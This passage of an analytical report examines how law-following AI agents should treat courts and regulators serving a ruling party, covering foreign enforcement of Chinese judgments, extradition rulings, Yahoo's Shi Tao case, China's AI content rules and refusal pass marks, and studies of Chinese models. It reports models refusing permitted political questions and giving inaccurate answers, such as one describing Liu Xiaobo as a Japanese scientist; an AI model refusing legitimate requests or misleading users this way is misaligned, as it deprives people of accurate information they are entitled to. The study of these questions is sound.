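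The prediction rule would also distribute the remaining leeway unfairly. The company could still withhold its payment and the county could still send its demolition orders, because the agent would expect the courts to excuse them. The resident would lose even the chance of going unprosecuted.

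## When do foreign courts and companies defer to party-led courts?

Foreign judges and companies already have to decide how far to trust courts led by a ruling party. Judges in the United States and New Zealand have usually been willing to enforce Chinese money judgments unless the losing side could point to something wrong with how its own case was handled. Judges deciding whether to extradite someone to China have applied closer scrutiny. Companies operating in China have less freedom than foreign judges because Chinese law binds them directly. Yahoo's compliance with that law helped put a journalist in prison.

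### The American rule on impartial tribunals

A creditor who wins a lawsuit in China may find that the debtor's money is in the United States. He can ask an American court to recognise the judgment, which means accepting the result without trying the dispute again. State law governs the request. *Chinese Judgments and Due Process*, a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, reports that 38 states and the District of Columbia have adopted one of two model statutes, from 1962 and 2005. Under both, a court normally has to recognise a foreign money judgment. But it must refuse if the judgment comes from a judicial system without impartial tribunals or without procedures compatible with due process, the American term for basic fairness in legal proceedings.

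*Against Systemic Review of Foreign Judgments* (Dodge, 2023) traces the rule to *Hilton v. Guyot*, an 1895 case in which the US Supreme Court favoured recognising judgments from systems "likely to secure an impartial administration of justice". When lawyers discussed the draft 1962 statute, some mentioned China, the Soviet Union and Cuba as countries it might cover. The drafters chose a general description over a list of countries because circumstances could change.

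The rule's drafters had party-led courts in mind from the start, but American judges have rarely applied it. Dodge, a law professor who wants to abolish the rule, cites a study of 587 American decisions from 2000 to 2017 that found six refusals on this ground. He thinks only two of them should count.

### Shanghai Yongrun v. Kashi Galaxy

In 2016 Shanghai Yongrun, an investment company, paid 200 million yuan for 1.667 per cent of an internet company. The next year the seller, Kashi Galaxy, and a man named Maodong Xu agreed to buy the stake back, but paid only part of the price. Chinese law governed the contract, which let the investor sue in Beijing. The investor sued there and won about 64 million yuan in December 2018. The defendants had a lawyer at the trial, and a higher court upheld the judgment in 2019. The Beijing court then found no assets to seize, so the investor sued in New York.

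Xu asked the New York court to dismiss the suit at the outset. He argued that no Chinese judgment could meet the American standard, and relied on the US State Department's human-rights reports for 2018 and 2019. The trial judge, Arthur Engoron, agreed in *Shanghai Yongrun Inv. Mgt. Co., Ltd. v Kashi Galaxy Venture Capital Co* (2021). According to the passages Engoron quoted from the reports, Chinese judges regularly received instructions on how to rule, particularly in politically sensitive cases, a Party-controlled committee decided most major cases, and civil courts faced the same limits on their independence as criminal courts.

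The investor replied that this was an ordinary commercial dispute, but Engoron noted that it involved a company preparing to list its shares in a heavily regulated market. He also thought it didn't matter that the defendants had a lawyer and an appeal, because the rule "addresses the entire system, not just the underlying litigation".

In *Shanghai Yongrun Inv. Mgt. Co., Ltd v Maodong Xu* (2022), five judges of New York's Appellate Division unanimously reversed a trial judge who had dismissed an investor's suit to enforce a Chinese judgment. They held that the suit could go ahead because the investor had alleged that the defendants had a hearing, a lawyer and a right to appeal. A New York court can dismiss a suit at the outset based on documents only if they settle the matter conclusively, and the judges held that the State Department's reports on China were not documents of that kind. In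 any case, they wrote, the reports mainly discussed politically sensitive matters and did not "utterly refute" the claim that the system handling this contract dispute was fair.

The last reason leaves out the sentence about civil courts, which Engoron had quoted. The judges can still be right, because the American rule requires tribunals to be impartial but doesn't mention independence. A judge whose career depends on the Party isn't independent, but he can still be impartial between two companies if nobody in the Party cares which of them wins. The evidence on Chinese commercial suits suggests roughly the same.

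In the reversal, the judges decided only that the reports were not enough to dismiss the lawsuit at the outset. They did not find that China's courts are impartial, and Xu has since pleaded the system-wide defence again. *Chinese Judgments Go Global*, by Wenliang Zhang and Meng Yu in TLB, reads too much into the reversal in taking it to mean that complaints about a whole system can't replace evidence about the particular case.

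Xu also pleaded fraud. He alleged that on the day he signed the repurchase agreement, the investor's principal came to his office with a deputy bureau chief from China's Ministry of Public Security, who said that a police car was waiting outside and would take him away if he didn't sign. Xu said he couldn't tell the Beijing court about this because he was still under threat. Judge Engoron rejected the defence in *Shanghai Yongrun Inv. Mgt. Co., Ltd. v Kashi Galaxy Venture Capital Co* (2024) because the official was neither a party to the Chinese lawsuit nor a lawyer in it. The New York Appellate Division restored the defence in November 2025, in *Shanghai Yongrun Inv. Mgt. Co. Ltd. v Kashi Galaxy Venture Capital Co* (2025), and ordered the investor to hand over evidence. Nobody has yet proved or disproved Xu's account.

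If it is true, an AI agent reading the Beijing judgment would find only a signed contract and an unpaid debt. A filter that checks only for influence on the court would miss the abuse, as in the resident's case.

### Who has to prove what

Because instructions and threats leave little evidence, the result often depends on which side has the burden of proof. New York changed its rule on this while these disputes were under way. Its courts had read the 1962 statute as requiring the creditor to first show that the foreign system was fair. In *Liu v. Guan*, decided in March 2024, another panel of the Appellate Division applied that reading to a debtor who had persuaded a New York court to send a loan dispute to China and then failed to appear there. The creditor won by default and brought the Chinese judgment back to New York, but offered little other evidence. The judges agreed that the State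 Department's reports didn't prove the Chinese system unfair, but held that the creditor hadn't shown it to be fair either.

New York had adopted the 2005 statute in 2021, but the older version still governed that case. The 2005 statute shifts the burden of proof to the party resisting a judgment, who must now prove nearly every ground for refusing it (New York State Senate, *Grounds for non-recognition*, 2021). TLB expects both sides to hire experts on the foreign legal system, at some expense.

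An AI agent that can't tell whether officials interfered in a ruling also needs a default for whether to trust it. If it trusts rulings until someone proves interference, it will trust nearly all of them, including most of those that a committee dictated. Requiring proof of fairness instead would make it reject many ordinary debt judgments that no official ever looked at.

### Judging the system or the proceeding

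The leading case in which American courts condemned a whole court system is *Bridgeway v. Citibank*. A Liberian company had an account at Citibank's branch in Monrovia, which closed during the civil war. The company and the bank disagreed over whether the balance of 189,376.66 was owed in American or Liberian dollars. Citibank won at trial, but Liberia's Supreme Court reversed in 1995.

*Bridgeway Corp v Citibank* (Chin 1999) describes how Liberia's Supreme Court came under the control of warring factions. Under the constitution, the president nominated justices, the senate confirmed them and they served for life, but from 1992 the factions divided the seats among themselves. A Liberian lawyer who had acted for Citibank's branch testified that the justices were commonly known to serve at the pleasure of the faction leaders, and the State Department's reports supported him. Denny Chin, the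 federal trial judge, ruled for Citibank although only Bridgeway had asked for judgment. He held that Citibank had not conceded the fairness of Liberia's courts by defending itself there without objecting to them. An appeals court upheld his ruling in 2000, as Kelley Drye's *Using State Department Country Reports to Prevent Recognition of Negative Foreign Decisions* explains.

The factions had clearly captured Liberia's court. They ignored the constitution, and in 1997 their leaders admitted this and dismissed the justices before an election. American judges could therefore assess the court by Liberia's own rules. China's courts would meet that standard more easily, because Party leadership is one of China's rules. But the American statute doesn't depend on whether a country follows its own rules, so a Chinese creditor can't rely on official doctrine if his opponent proves that the judges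 were partial.

Dodge, who wrote a brief urging the reversal in *Shanghai Yongrun*, thinks courts should stop judging foreign legal systems as a whole. If the 2021 ruling had stood, no Chinese judgment would have been enforceable in New York. Chinese courts recognise American judgments on the basis of reciprocity, so they would probably have stopped doing so. The State Department has also expressed concern about judicial independence or corruption in 141 other countries. Dodge prefers two narrower grounds in the 2005 statute, which allow a court to refuse a judgment if there is substantial doubt about the foreign court's integrity in that case or if the particular proceeding was unfair. The statute's official comments give bribery and political bias as examples.

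His approach avoids condemning thousands of harmless judgments, but it relies on evidence that a party-state can keep secret. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2009 in *Yukos Capital v. Rosneft*. Russian authorities had broken up the oil company Yukos, and state-owned Rosneft had acquired its main production business. Arbitrators in Moscow ordered that business to repay loans from Yukos Capital, a company in the Yukos group, and Russian courts then annulled the awards.

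The Dutch judges enforced the awards anyway. They found it likely that the Russian courts had been neither impartial nor independent, because Rosneft was so closely tied to the state. State influence on courts is normally hidden, so the judges didn't require direct proof and inferred it from the state's interest in the outcome and the treatment of other cases about Yukos. The finding covered only those cases, not Russian judgments in general. In 2012 the English Court of Appeal held that the finding didn't settle the question in England, where courts apply their own standard.

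The Amsterdam method suits an agent better than either American approach, because an agent can often find out who the parties are and what the state stands to gain. In the county's land seizure, an agent using this method would treat a ruling for the county with suspicion even without finding the committee's request. The method would be harder to apply to commercial cases in China, where state-owned companies are parties to many ordinary lawsuits, because someone would have to decide how large the state's interest must be before it counts.

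Deming Shi had guaranteed a coal trader's debts to a state-owned company, and the high court in Hebei province ordered him to pay about 24 million New Zealand dollars. In New Zealand in 2020, he argued that Chinese courts aren't independent of the government and so aren't really courts. According to Wass's *The enforcement of Chinese money judgments in common law courts*, the New Zealand High Court rejected this argument but said political interference could matter if Shi showed that it had made his own case unfair. Wass reports that a different judge of the same court gave the argument more weight a year later.

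The High Court finally ordered enforcement in December 2024, after Zhang testified as an expert that China's judiciary is trustworthy (Yu 2025, *New Zealand Court Enforces Chinese Judgment Despite "Natural Justice" Challenge*). The Court of Appeal then ordered a review of Shi's claim that the other side had obtained the judgment by fraud (nzbloglex 2025, *Fraud*). Xu in New York and Shi in New Zealand both began by attacking the whole Chinese system, but both have so far got further with allegations about their own cases.

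Such challenges are still unusual. TLB's *Enforcing Chinese Judgments* calls the enforcement of Chinese judgments in American courts routine. But China Justice Observer counted only 21 Chinese judgments recognised anywhere abroad from 2016 to 2025, up from nine in the previous ten years, according to Zhang and Yu. Most creditors never try to enforce their judgments abroad, so these cases are a small sample of commercial disputes in which the debtor had enough money abroad to be worth pursuing.

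### Sending a person to China

In an extradition case there is usually no judgment yet, so judges have to predict what will happen to the person after he arrives. An AI agent also has to predict rulings, but the judges use their prediction to decide whether to protect him.

The European Convention on Human Rights bars states from sending anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. The European Court of Human Rights applied this test in *Liu v. Poland* in October 2022. China wanted Hung Tao Liu, a Taiwanese man, for telecommunications fraud, and the Polish courts had allowed his extradition. Someone facing extradition normally has to show why they in particular are in danger. But the European Court held that torture in Chinese detention was so credibly and consistently reported that it amounted to a general situation of violence. Liu therefore only had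 to show that he would be held in a Chinese detention centre or prison.

This is a judgment about a whole system, of the kind the New York appeal court had declined to make earlier that year, but it concerns police cells and prisons rather than judges. The Convention also bars extradition to face a trial so unfair that it amounts to a "flagrant denial of justice", a much higher threshold than ordinary unfairness. The court did not need to rule on whether Liu's trial would have been that unfair, because it had already decided the case on the risk of ill-treatment.

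New Zealand's Supreme Court took a different approach to the extradition of Kyung Yup Kim, a South Korean citizen living in New Zealand whom China accused of murdering a woman in Shanghai in 2009. The court asked whether there were substantial grounds for believing that he faced a real risk of torture. It also asked whether there was a real risk that his trial would depart from international standards in a way that deprived him of a key benefit of the right to a fair trial. China had given diplomatic assurances about his treatment, including visits by New Zealand officials. In 2021 the court required the justice minister to make further inquiries, and in April 2022 a majority held that the minister could reasonably rely on the answers.

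The two courts disagreed mainly about whether a promise concerning one prisoner can outweigh a bad general record. Such a promise works only if the leadership can make police and prison staff keep it, so it depends on the same centralised control that worries outsiders. Kim's case had no obvious political element, and China had an interest in showing other countries that it keeps its word. An AI agent asked to help with an ordinary arrest inside China would have no such promise to rely on, and no foreign diplomats would be checking on the prisoner.

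### Companies under Chinese law

A company with staff and servers in China can be punished for refusing an order there, whereas a foreign court that refuses to recognise a Chinese judgment breaks no Chinese law. The main international guidance for companies is the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, they should look for ways to honour the principles of those rights. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross human-rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance, whatever the local law is.

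According to the official commentary, a company that cannot fully meet the standard should still respect human rights "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and be able to demonstrate its efforts. Local law is therefore not a complete excuse, but the commentary doesn't instruct companies to break it.

Yahoo's best-known case in China predates the principles. In 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha, used a Yahoo account to send an overseas website his notes on a Party instruction to the press about the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown. State security officers asked Yahoo's Chinese business for information about the account, and it complied. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years for illegally providing state secrets to foreigners, and cited the information from Yahoo as evidence. Yahoo told the US Congress in 2006 that it hadn't known the nature of the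 investigation, but a copy of the request that later surfaced mentioned state secrets. The company apologised and settled a lawsuit with Shi's family in 2007. Shi left prison in 2013.

A law-following agent handling that request would probably have complied too, because it would have correctly predicted that a Chinese court would uphold the request and convict the user. Filtering out improper influences wouldn't have changed much, because the officers were using an official channel. Even an agent that read the constitution for itself would have found that Article 40, which protects private correspondence, makes an exception for state security and criminal investigations.

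Principle 23 would have required more of Yahoo, which could have asked for the legal basis in writing, read the request narrowly and handed over as little as possible, though an account holder's location alone may have been enough to identify Shi. Not storing the data in China would have been more effective. When Google opened a Chinese search site in 2006, it left out its email and blogging services so that it wouldn't hold users' private messages there. An AI agent receives a request after someone else has decided what data to keep, and it can't withdraw a service or negotiate with a ministry unless its developers have given it a way to call on people who can.

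### Where the pattern misleads an agent

Foreign courts defer to Chinese rulings most readily when two businesses dispute a debt and have chosen a Chinese court themselves. They are more cautious when the state has a stake in the result or someone alleges a threat, and more cautious still when a person could be tortured. The difference between money and liberty explains only part of this, since American legislators evidently also cared what a money judgment was for. A libel judgment is a money judgment, but under New York's statute a creditor can enforce a foreign one only by showing that the foreign law, as applied in that case, protected free speech at least as well as American law would have.

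An agent inside China couldn't simply copy this practice. When a New York judge refuses to recognise a Beijing judgment, it remains binding in Beijing, and the judge has expressed no view on whether it is Chinese law. His reasons can include reciprocity with China's courts, which has nothing to do with whether the ruling was correct. He also decides after the event, hears both sides and can order them to produce evidence, whereas the agent decides before any court has ruled and usually hears only from its user.

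The categories are also harder to separate in daily work than in a court's list of cases. The county's demolition order concerns property, but the family may lose its home before any appeal. A tax demand concerns money, but it can close a newspaper. The request to Yahoo was for a few lines of account information, and the company's staff may have handled it as routine paperwork.

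## What do Chinese rules already require of AI systems?

Companies that offer AI to the Chinese public must legally ensure that their systems' output upholds the Communist Party's official values. Regulators check a chatbot before it launches and can punish the company afterwards, usually without going to court. An agent that followed every Chinese rule would therefore refuse some political requests, even if it never tried to predict how a court would rule.

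### Banned content

As of early November 2026, China had no national AI law, though Caixin reported that the government would speed up work on one. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but exempt organisations that build or use such systems without offering them to the public there.

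Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in an English translation by the law firm Sidley, requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to adhere to "the core socialist values". It also prohibits them from inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. Under the Measures, providers are responsible for what their systems generate. If they find illegal content, they must stop the output, correct the model and report to the regulator.

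A draft from April 2023 had also required generated content to be true and accurate. After a public consultation, the regulators kept the political duty but asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy, and they added the exemption for systems that the public can't use.

The twelve core socialist values include freedom, democracy and the rule of law as well as patriotism and harmony, and since 2018 the constitution has committed the state to promoting them. An agent given only this list might reasonably conclude that a resident who criticises a county official is practising several of the values. Regulators have ruled out that reading by defining a violation as the presence of certain banned content.

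The definition is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 kinds of risk, eight of them under the heading of core socialist values. Many countries restrict some of the eight, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred. Others are plainly political, including inciting subversion, "harming the national image" and undermining national unity or social stability. The list makes no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of a local scandal could count as harming the national image.

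### The test a chatbot has to pass

Companies first have to sample each source of training data and drop it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes all eight political and moral risks. They then filter the remaining data, partly with a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks. They should update the library every week.

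They then test the finished model on questions they have written themselves. The standard's suggested method, as CSET translates it, has three main tests.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: does the answer contain any of the 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers contain none |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
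| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | refuses at most 5% |

The model must therefore refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled questions that it should refuse, and at most 15 of 300 that it should answer. The questions it should answer have to include some about China's political system, history and revolutionary martyrs, so a company can't pass by blocking everything about Chinese politics. The model has to discuss the political system without producing banned content, and the safest way to do that is presumably to repeat the official account. Measuring only refusals would miss this effect.

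The main text tells companies to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. It doesn't specify whether a question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown should be refused. Each company decides that when it writes its question banks, and a cautious company will mark doubtful questions for refusal.

These requirements have less legal force than they appear to. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the appendix with the pass marks is labelled "for Reference". But a public chatbot that can influence opinion must go through a safety assessment and register with the regulator. The technical document on which the standard was based, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws), tells companies to assess themselves against its requirements and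 submit the report when they register. A company that ignored the standard would still have to convince the regulator in some other way that its service is safe.

CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard's drafters include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

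### Companions and agents

Rules for human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners, took effect on 15 July 2026. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) mentions users' emotional dependence among the problems that prompted them. The rules also ban much the same political content as those covering search assistants. The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises Article 8 as banning content that violates socialist core values, incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

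China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued the country's first national policy on AI agents in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates it in full. Developers are to build in rules and "behavioral guardrails" so that agents operate lawfully. They must also distinguish between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions the agent may make alone. For sensitive industries, regulators will decide where agents may operate and can require registration, testing and recalls.

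Much of this resembles law-following AI. But the Chinese policy requires agents to comply with "mainstream societal values" as well as laws and regulations, so a legal act can still break the rules. To apply the values requirement, the policy relies on "professional institutions" with experience of producing and reviewing content, presumably publishers and media organisations. It doesn't mention courts.

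The May policy sets no penalties of its own. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would be harder to ignore. In the meantime officials and companies have issued several softer documents:

- In September the committee that writes the technical standards published TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which has an annex on managing the risks of agents. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that it isn't compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick.
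- In November a state research institute and companies including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba signed a pact, which Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) describes. It commits them to making agents obey the law and public morals.
- Later that month the National Data Bureau published a draft under which AI companies must not generate content contrary to "mainstream values", according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). A company that had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions could use this as grounds for reducing or avoiding liability.

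The policy on agents also supports adapting exported Chinese agents to local laws and cultural practices, which seems to imply that an agent in Jakarta should follow Indonesian law.

### A political duty that no court has reviewed

Suppose a student in Wuhan asks her AI agent for a short biography, for her own use, of Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison for inciting subversion. If the agent considered only how a court would treat her, it would predict almost no risk, since prosecutors rarely charge anyone for reading. But the company that provides the agent has its own duty regarding what the agent writes, and it would break the 2023 measures by letting the agent produce an honest biography that harms the national image.

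The agent itself would break the law by giving its own answer about Liu's life. The law requires it to stay silent or give an approved version, so the more reliably it follows the rules on AI services, the more reliably it protects the Party's account of events.

No Chinese court is known to have reviewed the duty to uphold core socialist values in AI output. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, people can't sue directly over a regulation or ministerial rule. Someone who sues over a particular official decision can ask the court to examine the lower-level documents behind it, but not ministerial rules like the 2023 measures. A company could still challenge a fine. The judges would then "refer to" the measures, which in theory lets them disregard a provision that contradicts a statute. An argument that the duty contradicts a statute would be weak, because the Cybersecurity Law, itself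 a statute, has a similar list of banned content.

Companies also have little reason to sue a regulator whose cooperation they need for every new service. If officials delay a registration, there may be no formal decision to challenge. The student could complain about a refusal, but the measures give her no right to an answer.

The Hangzhou Internet Court came closest to the issue in a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a man wrong information about a university campus and promised him compensation if it was mistaken. The court rejected his claim, holding that the provider had a strict duty to keep out harmful content that the law prohibits but only had to take reasonable care over ordinary accuracy. The judges took the strict duty for granted, and the case gave them no reason to consider its political part.

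An agent using the prediction rule would thus have no rulings to base a forecast on. It could look at the standard, but the most current guidance is in companies' keyword libraries, which change weekly and aren't public. The filtered prediction rule doesn't help either, because there is no judge whom anyone could improperly influence.

### Reasons and objections

Officials justify the rules as a way to both develop AI and keep it safe. Article 3 of the 2023 measures gives development and security equal weight. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) says the July 2026 rules aim to support the industry's healthy growth, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights. Official documents count political content as part of security. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*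 (2026), a Korean commentary, notes that the AI risks listed in the September framework include illegal information that threatens ideological security. The commentary argues that China worries about AI escaping the order of state and society, whereas Americans worry about it escaping human control.

Defenders of the Chinese approach could borrow an argument from O'Keefe and colleagues, who object to a narrow group of developers choosing an AI system's values. China's government has taken that choice away from developers and published the rules, so a Chinese company can at least point to a legal text when a user asks why its chatbot won't answer.

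Critics argue that the rules extend existing censorship to a new technology, as the American pro-democracy organisation Freedom House did in its 2023 report on internet freedom. The wording is also so vague that a company can't know in advance what harms the national image, and it has far more to lose from one forbidden answer than from many needless refusals. Users can't rely on the constitution's promise of free speech, because no court can review whether the rules comply with it.

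The official case for restricting content is strongest when the content hurts someone, as fraud or incitement to ethnic violence does, and much weaker when the content is true but embarrasses the government. A public rule is better than a secret one, but the student asking about Liu sees only the answer. If that answer is fluent and wrong, she may never learn that a rule was involved.

### Tests of Chinese and foreign models

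*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, compares four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with several versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. Pan and Xu asked the models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and in English. They took the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site.

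DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the time and Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the GPT and Llama models stayed below 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more errors. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate, compared with at most 10 per cent for any foreign model. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

These figures don't show whether the models would pass the national standard. Pan and Xu chose topics the government had censored or would rather avoid, and a company might classify many of their questions as ones a model should answer. Most of the models they tested are now old and came out before the standard took effect. The choice of questions probably makes the gap look larger than it is in everyday use, since few people ask a chatbot mainly about banned events.

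In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The US government has an interest in this result. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to examine Chinese models for Party talking points, and the commerce secretary presented the findings as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The ratio also doesn't show how common these narratives were, and they could have been rare even in DeepSeek's answers.

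That doesn't make the finding wrong, and Pan and Xu's independent results agree with it. The centre's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had more mixed results, with heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English.

### Three causes of a refusal

A chatbot might refuse a question about Chinese politics because the law requires it, because the model learned from censored text, or because the company is more cautious than the law requires. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but outsiders have difficulty telling which one explains a refusal.

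The effect of training data is the easiest to isolate, because foreign models also learn from Chinese text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, found Chinese state-coordinated media in a widely used collection of training text. When they trained an open model on more of this material, its answers became more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers when asked in Chinese. So censorship can affect a model whose developer has never dealt with a Chinese regulator.

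Censored training data is less likely to explain refusals, because a model that has read nothing about an event will usually guess or make something up. The GPT and Llama models, which learned partly from the same Chinese internet, almost never declined Pan and Xu's questions. Pan and Xu also found that a model's country of origin made more difference than the language of the question, which suggests that developers deliberately trained the Chinese models to avoid these topics. The false description of Liu is more ambiguous, since the developer may have wanted to mislead people or the model may have filled a gap left by deleted pages.

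*R1dacted* (Naseh and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It examines DeepSeek's R1 model running on the researchers' own computers, where filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the answers. R1 still refused political questions that other models answered, so at least some of the censorship is in the model itself.

These studies cannot separate legal duty from a company's own caution, because either would lead the company to train its model in the same way. Two details are weak evidence that companies have some discretion. Pan and Xu found inaccurate answers in 8 per cent of cases for BaiChuan and 22 per cent for DeepSeek, though both companies worked under the same rules. Some of that difference may come from the quality of the models. Kimi's looser behaviour in English would make sense if Moonshot had concentrated on the audience that the Chinese rules protect, but Chinese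 training data could produce a similar pattern.

Researchers could run better tests by comparing versions of the same model from before and after 1 November 2025, when the standard took effect, though companies had seen drafts long before. They could also count refusals of harmless questions about Chinese geography or the text of the constitution. The standard tells companies to answer such questions, so frequent refusals would point to excessive caution or poor engineering. If the National Data Bureau's draft takes effect and companies become less afraid of a single mistake, a drop in refusals would suggest that fear of liability had caused some of them.

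China's 2023 measures on generative AI don't apply to someone in Toronto who downloads DeepSeek's R1 and runs it at home. No Canadian law requires her copy to refuse questions about Tiananmen, but it refuses them anyway. If she built a law-following agent on that model, the agent would be following restrictions that have no legal force where she lives, and she might easily mistake those restrictions for the agent's judgment about the law.

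## What should an AI do when courts serve a ruling party?

For most tasks an AI agent can do what a careful local lawyer would advise, because most tasks don't affect the ruling party's interests. For the rest there are at least five defensible answers. The agent could follow local law exactly as local courts state it. It could defer only to courts in legitimate legal systems. It could defer to party-led courts in ordinary disputes but not in political ones. It could follow local law except where that would breach minimum human rights standards. Or it could openly decline the troubling tasks, and its developer could keep it out of the country.

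Researchers who want to align AI with law have written about unjust laws but say little about courts that a ruling party leads by design. The case for some of these answers therefore has to be built from arguments made for other purposes.

### Law as a lower bound

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" for safe AI. They think a safe system has to obey the law but that this isn't enough, because the law doesn't cover many moral questions. They also accept that breaking the law is sometimes right, as in some acts of civil disobedience, and worry about AI systems that never resist a law or dispute an established interpretation of it.

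Treating the law as a lower bound on conduct works for laws that forbid harm, since an agent can obey a ban on fraud and still be more honest than the ban requires. It works much less well for laws that forbid the better act. For example, an agent that obeys China's content rules can't give the student in Wuhan an honest biography of Liu Xiaobo. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which laws belong in the lower bound.

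Kolt and colleagues leave open what an AI should do about laws less extreme than those supporting genocide or slavery. Their examples are a tax law that harms most of the population but that nobody has challenged, and one that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it by democratic means. They warn that AI systems that chose which laws to follow could make the law less clear and less equal, and in time "erode the rule of law itself". They note that the same problem arises when prosecutors decide whom to charge. One response they suggest is to align AI with international human rights where domestic law may violate them.

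The warning against applying the law selectively has less force in a party-state. If the Party decides which disputes are routine, the law is already applied selectively, whether or not an agent refuses to help convict a critic. But the warning still holds for commercial law, which Chinese courts apply far more evenly. An agent that ignored debt judgments because it disliked the Party would damage a part of the legal system that works.

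### Follow the local courts

This is a constructed position, since O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to developers' values only "in a republic". But they supply its main premise, that AI developers have no mandate to choose. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 remark that a programmer creates universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver". That power is uncomfortable when a Californian company writes rules for Californians, and worse when it writes them for people in Wuhan, who have no vote in California and little hope of suing there.

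An AI that follows local law also protects people from officials, even when it can't protect them from the Party. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy will withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. They use the story to show that if an AI agent replaced the warden, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. Chinese law also requires prisons to provide medical care, so an AI warden that followed Chinese law would refuse to forge the note, even without an independent court to tell it that the law forbids this.

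The argument from mandates does not show that an AI should help enforce China's laws, because a developer with no right to make those laws has no duty to help enforce them either. When a foreign company's agent declines to draft an indictment for subversion, the law stays in force and a human prosecutor can still draft it. One could answer that if a few companies' agents did most clerical work, their refusal would repeal a law in practice. This is a good reason for developers not to pick and choose among tax or planning laws, but a poor one for helping to imprison critics, since agents that always complied would let the government prosecute critics without relying on people who might hesitate.

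Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems might adopt what Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting the law as a standard instead of merely avoiding its penalties. They add that this acceptance could rest on seeing legal institutions as legitimate. In a party-state, training an AI to accept the law on that basis would come close to training it in political loyalty.

An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that following the spirit of the law requires an agent to infer the purpose behind each rule, which "collapses back into value alignment". If the rule is a Chinese speech offence, the agent has to infer the Party's purpose.

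### Defer only to legitimate legal systems

Kolt and colleagues come close to this answer. They write that people want AI to obey legal rules "provided those rules are themselves enacted in accordance with legitimate institutional processes". O'Keefe and colleagues attach a similar condition to their case for law. Neither group says that an agent should stop deferring where the condition fails, but the case for deferring seems to fail there too, because it loses its main premise.

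Critics can object that judging a whole legal system at once is too blunt, because it would strip a Beijing debt judgment of its authority along with a subversion conviction, as the New York trial judge's ruling in *Shanghai Yongrun* would have done. A defender can reply that legitimacy is only one reason to follow law. The practical reasons still hold in China, and they justify respecting an ordinary judgment regardless of who appointed the judge.

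But then the agent needs other guidance where those reasons don't settle what to do, as with a vague speech offence. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that law should be an AI's only constraint or that agents should never reason morally. In practice, though, an agent's moral reasoning comes largely from its developer, so in a country that failed the test, developers would regain the power that law was supposed to take from them. Hernandez Delgado doubts that law and values were ever competing options, partly because laws can embody the biases of dominant groups and different countries' laws can conflict.

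### Separate ordinary cases from political ones

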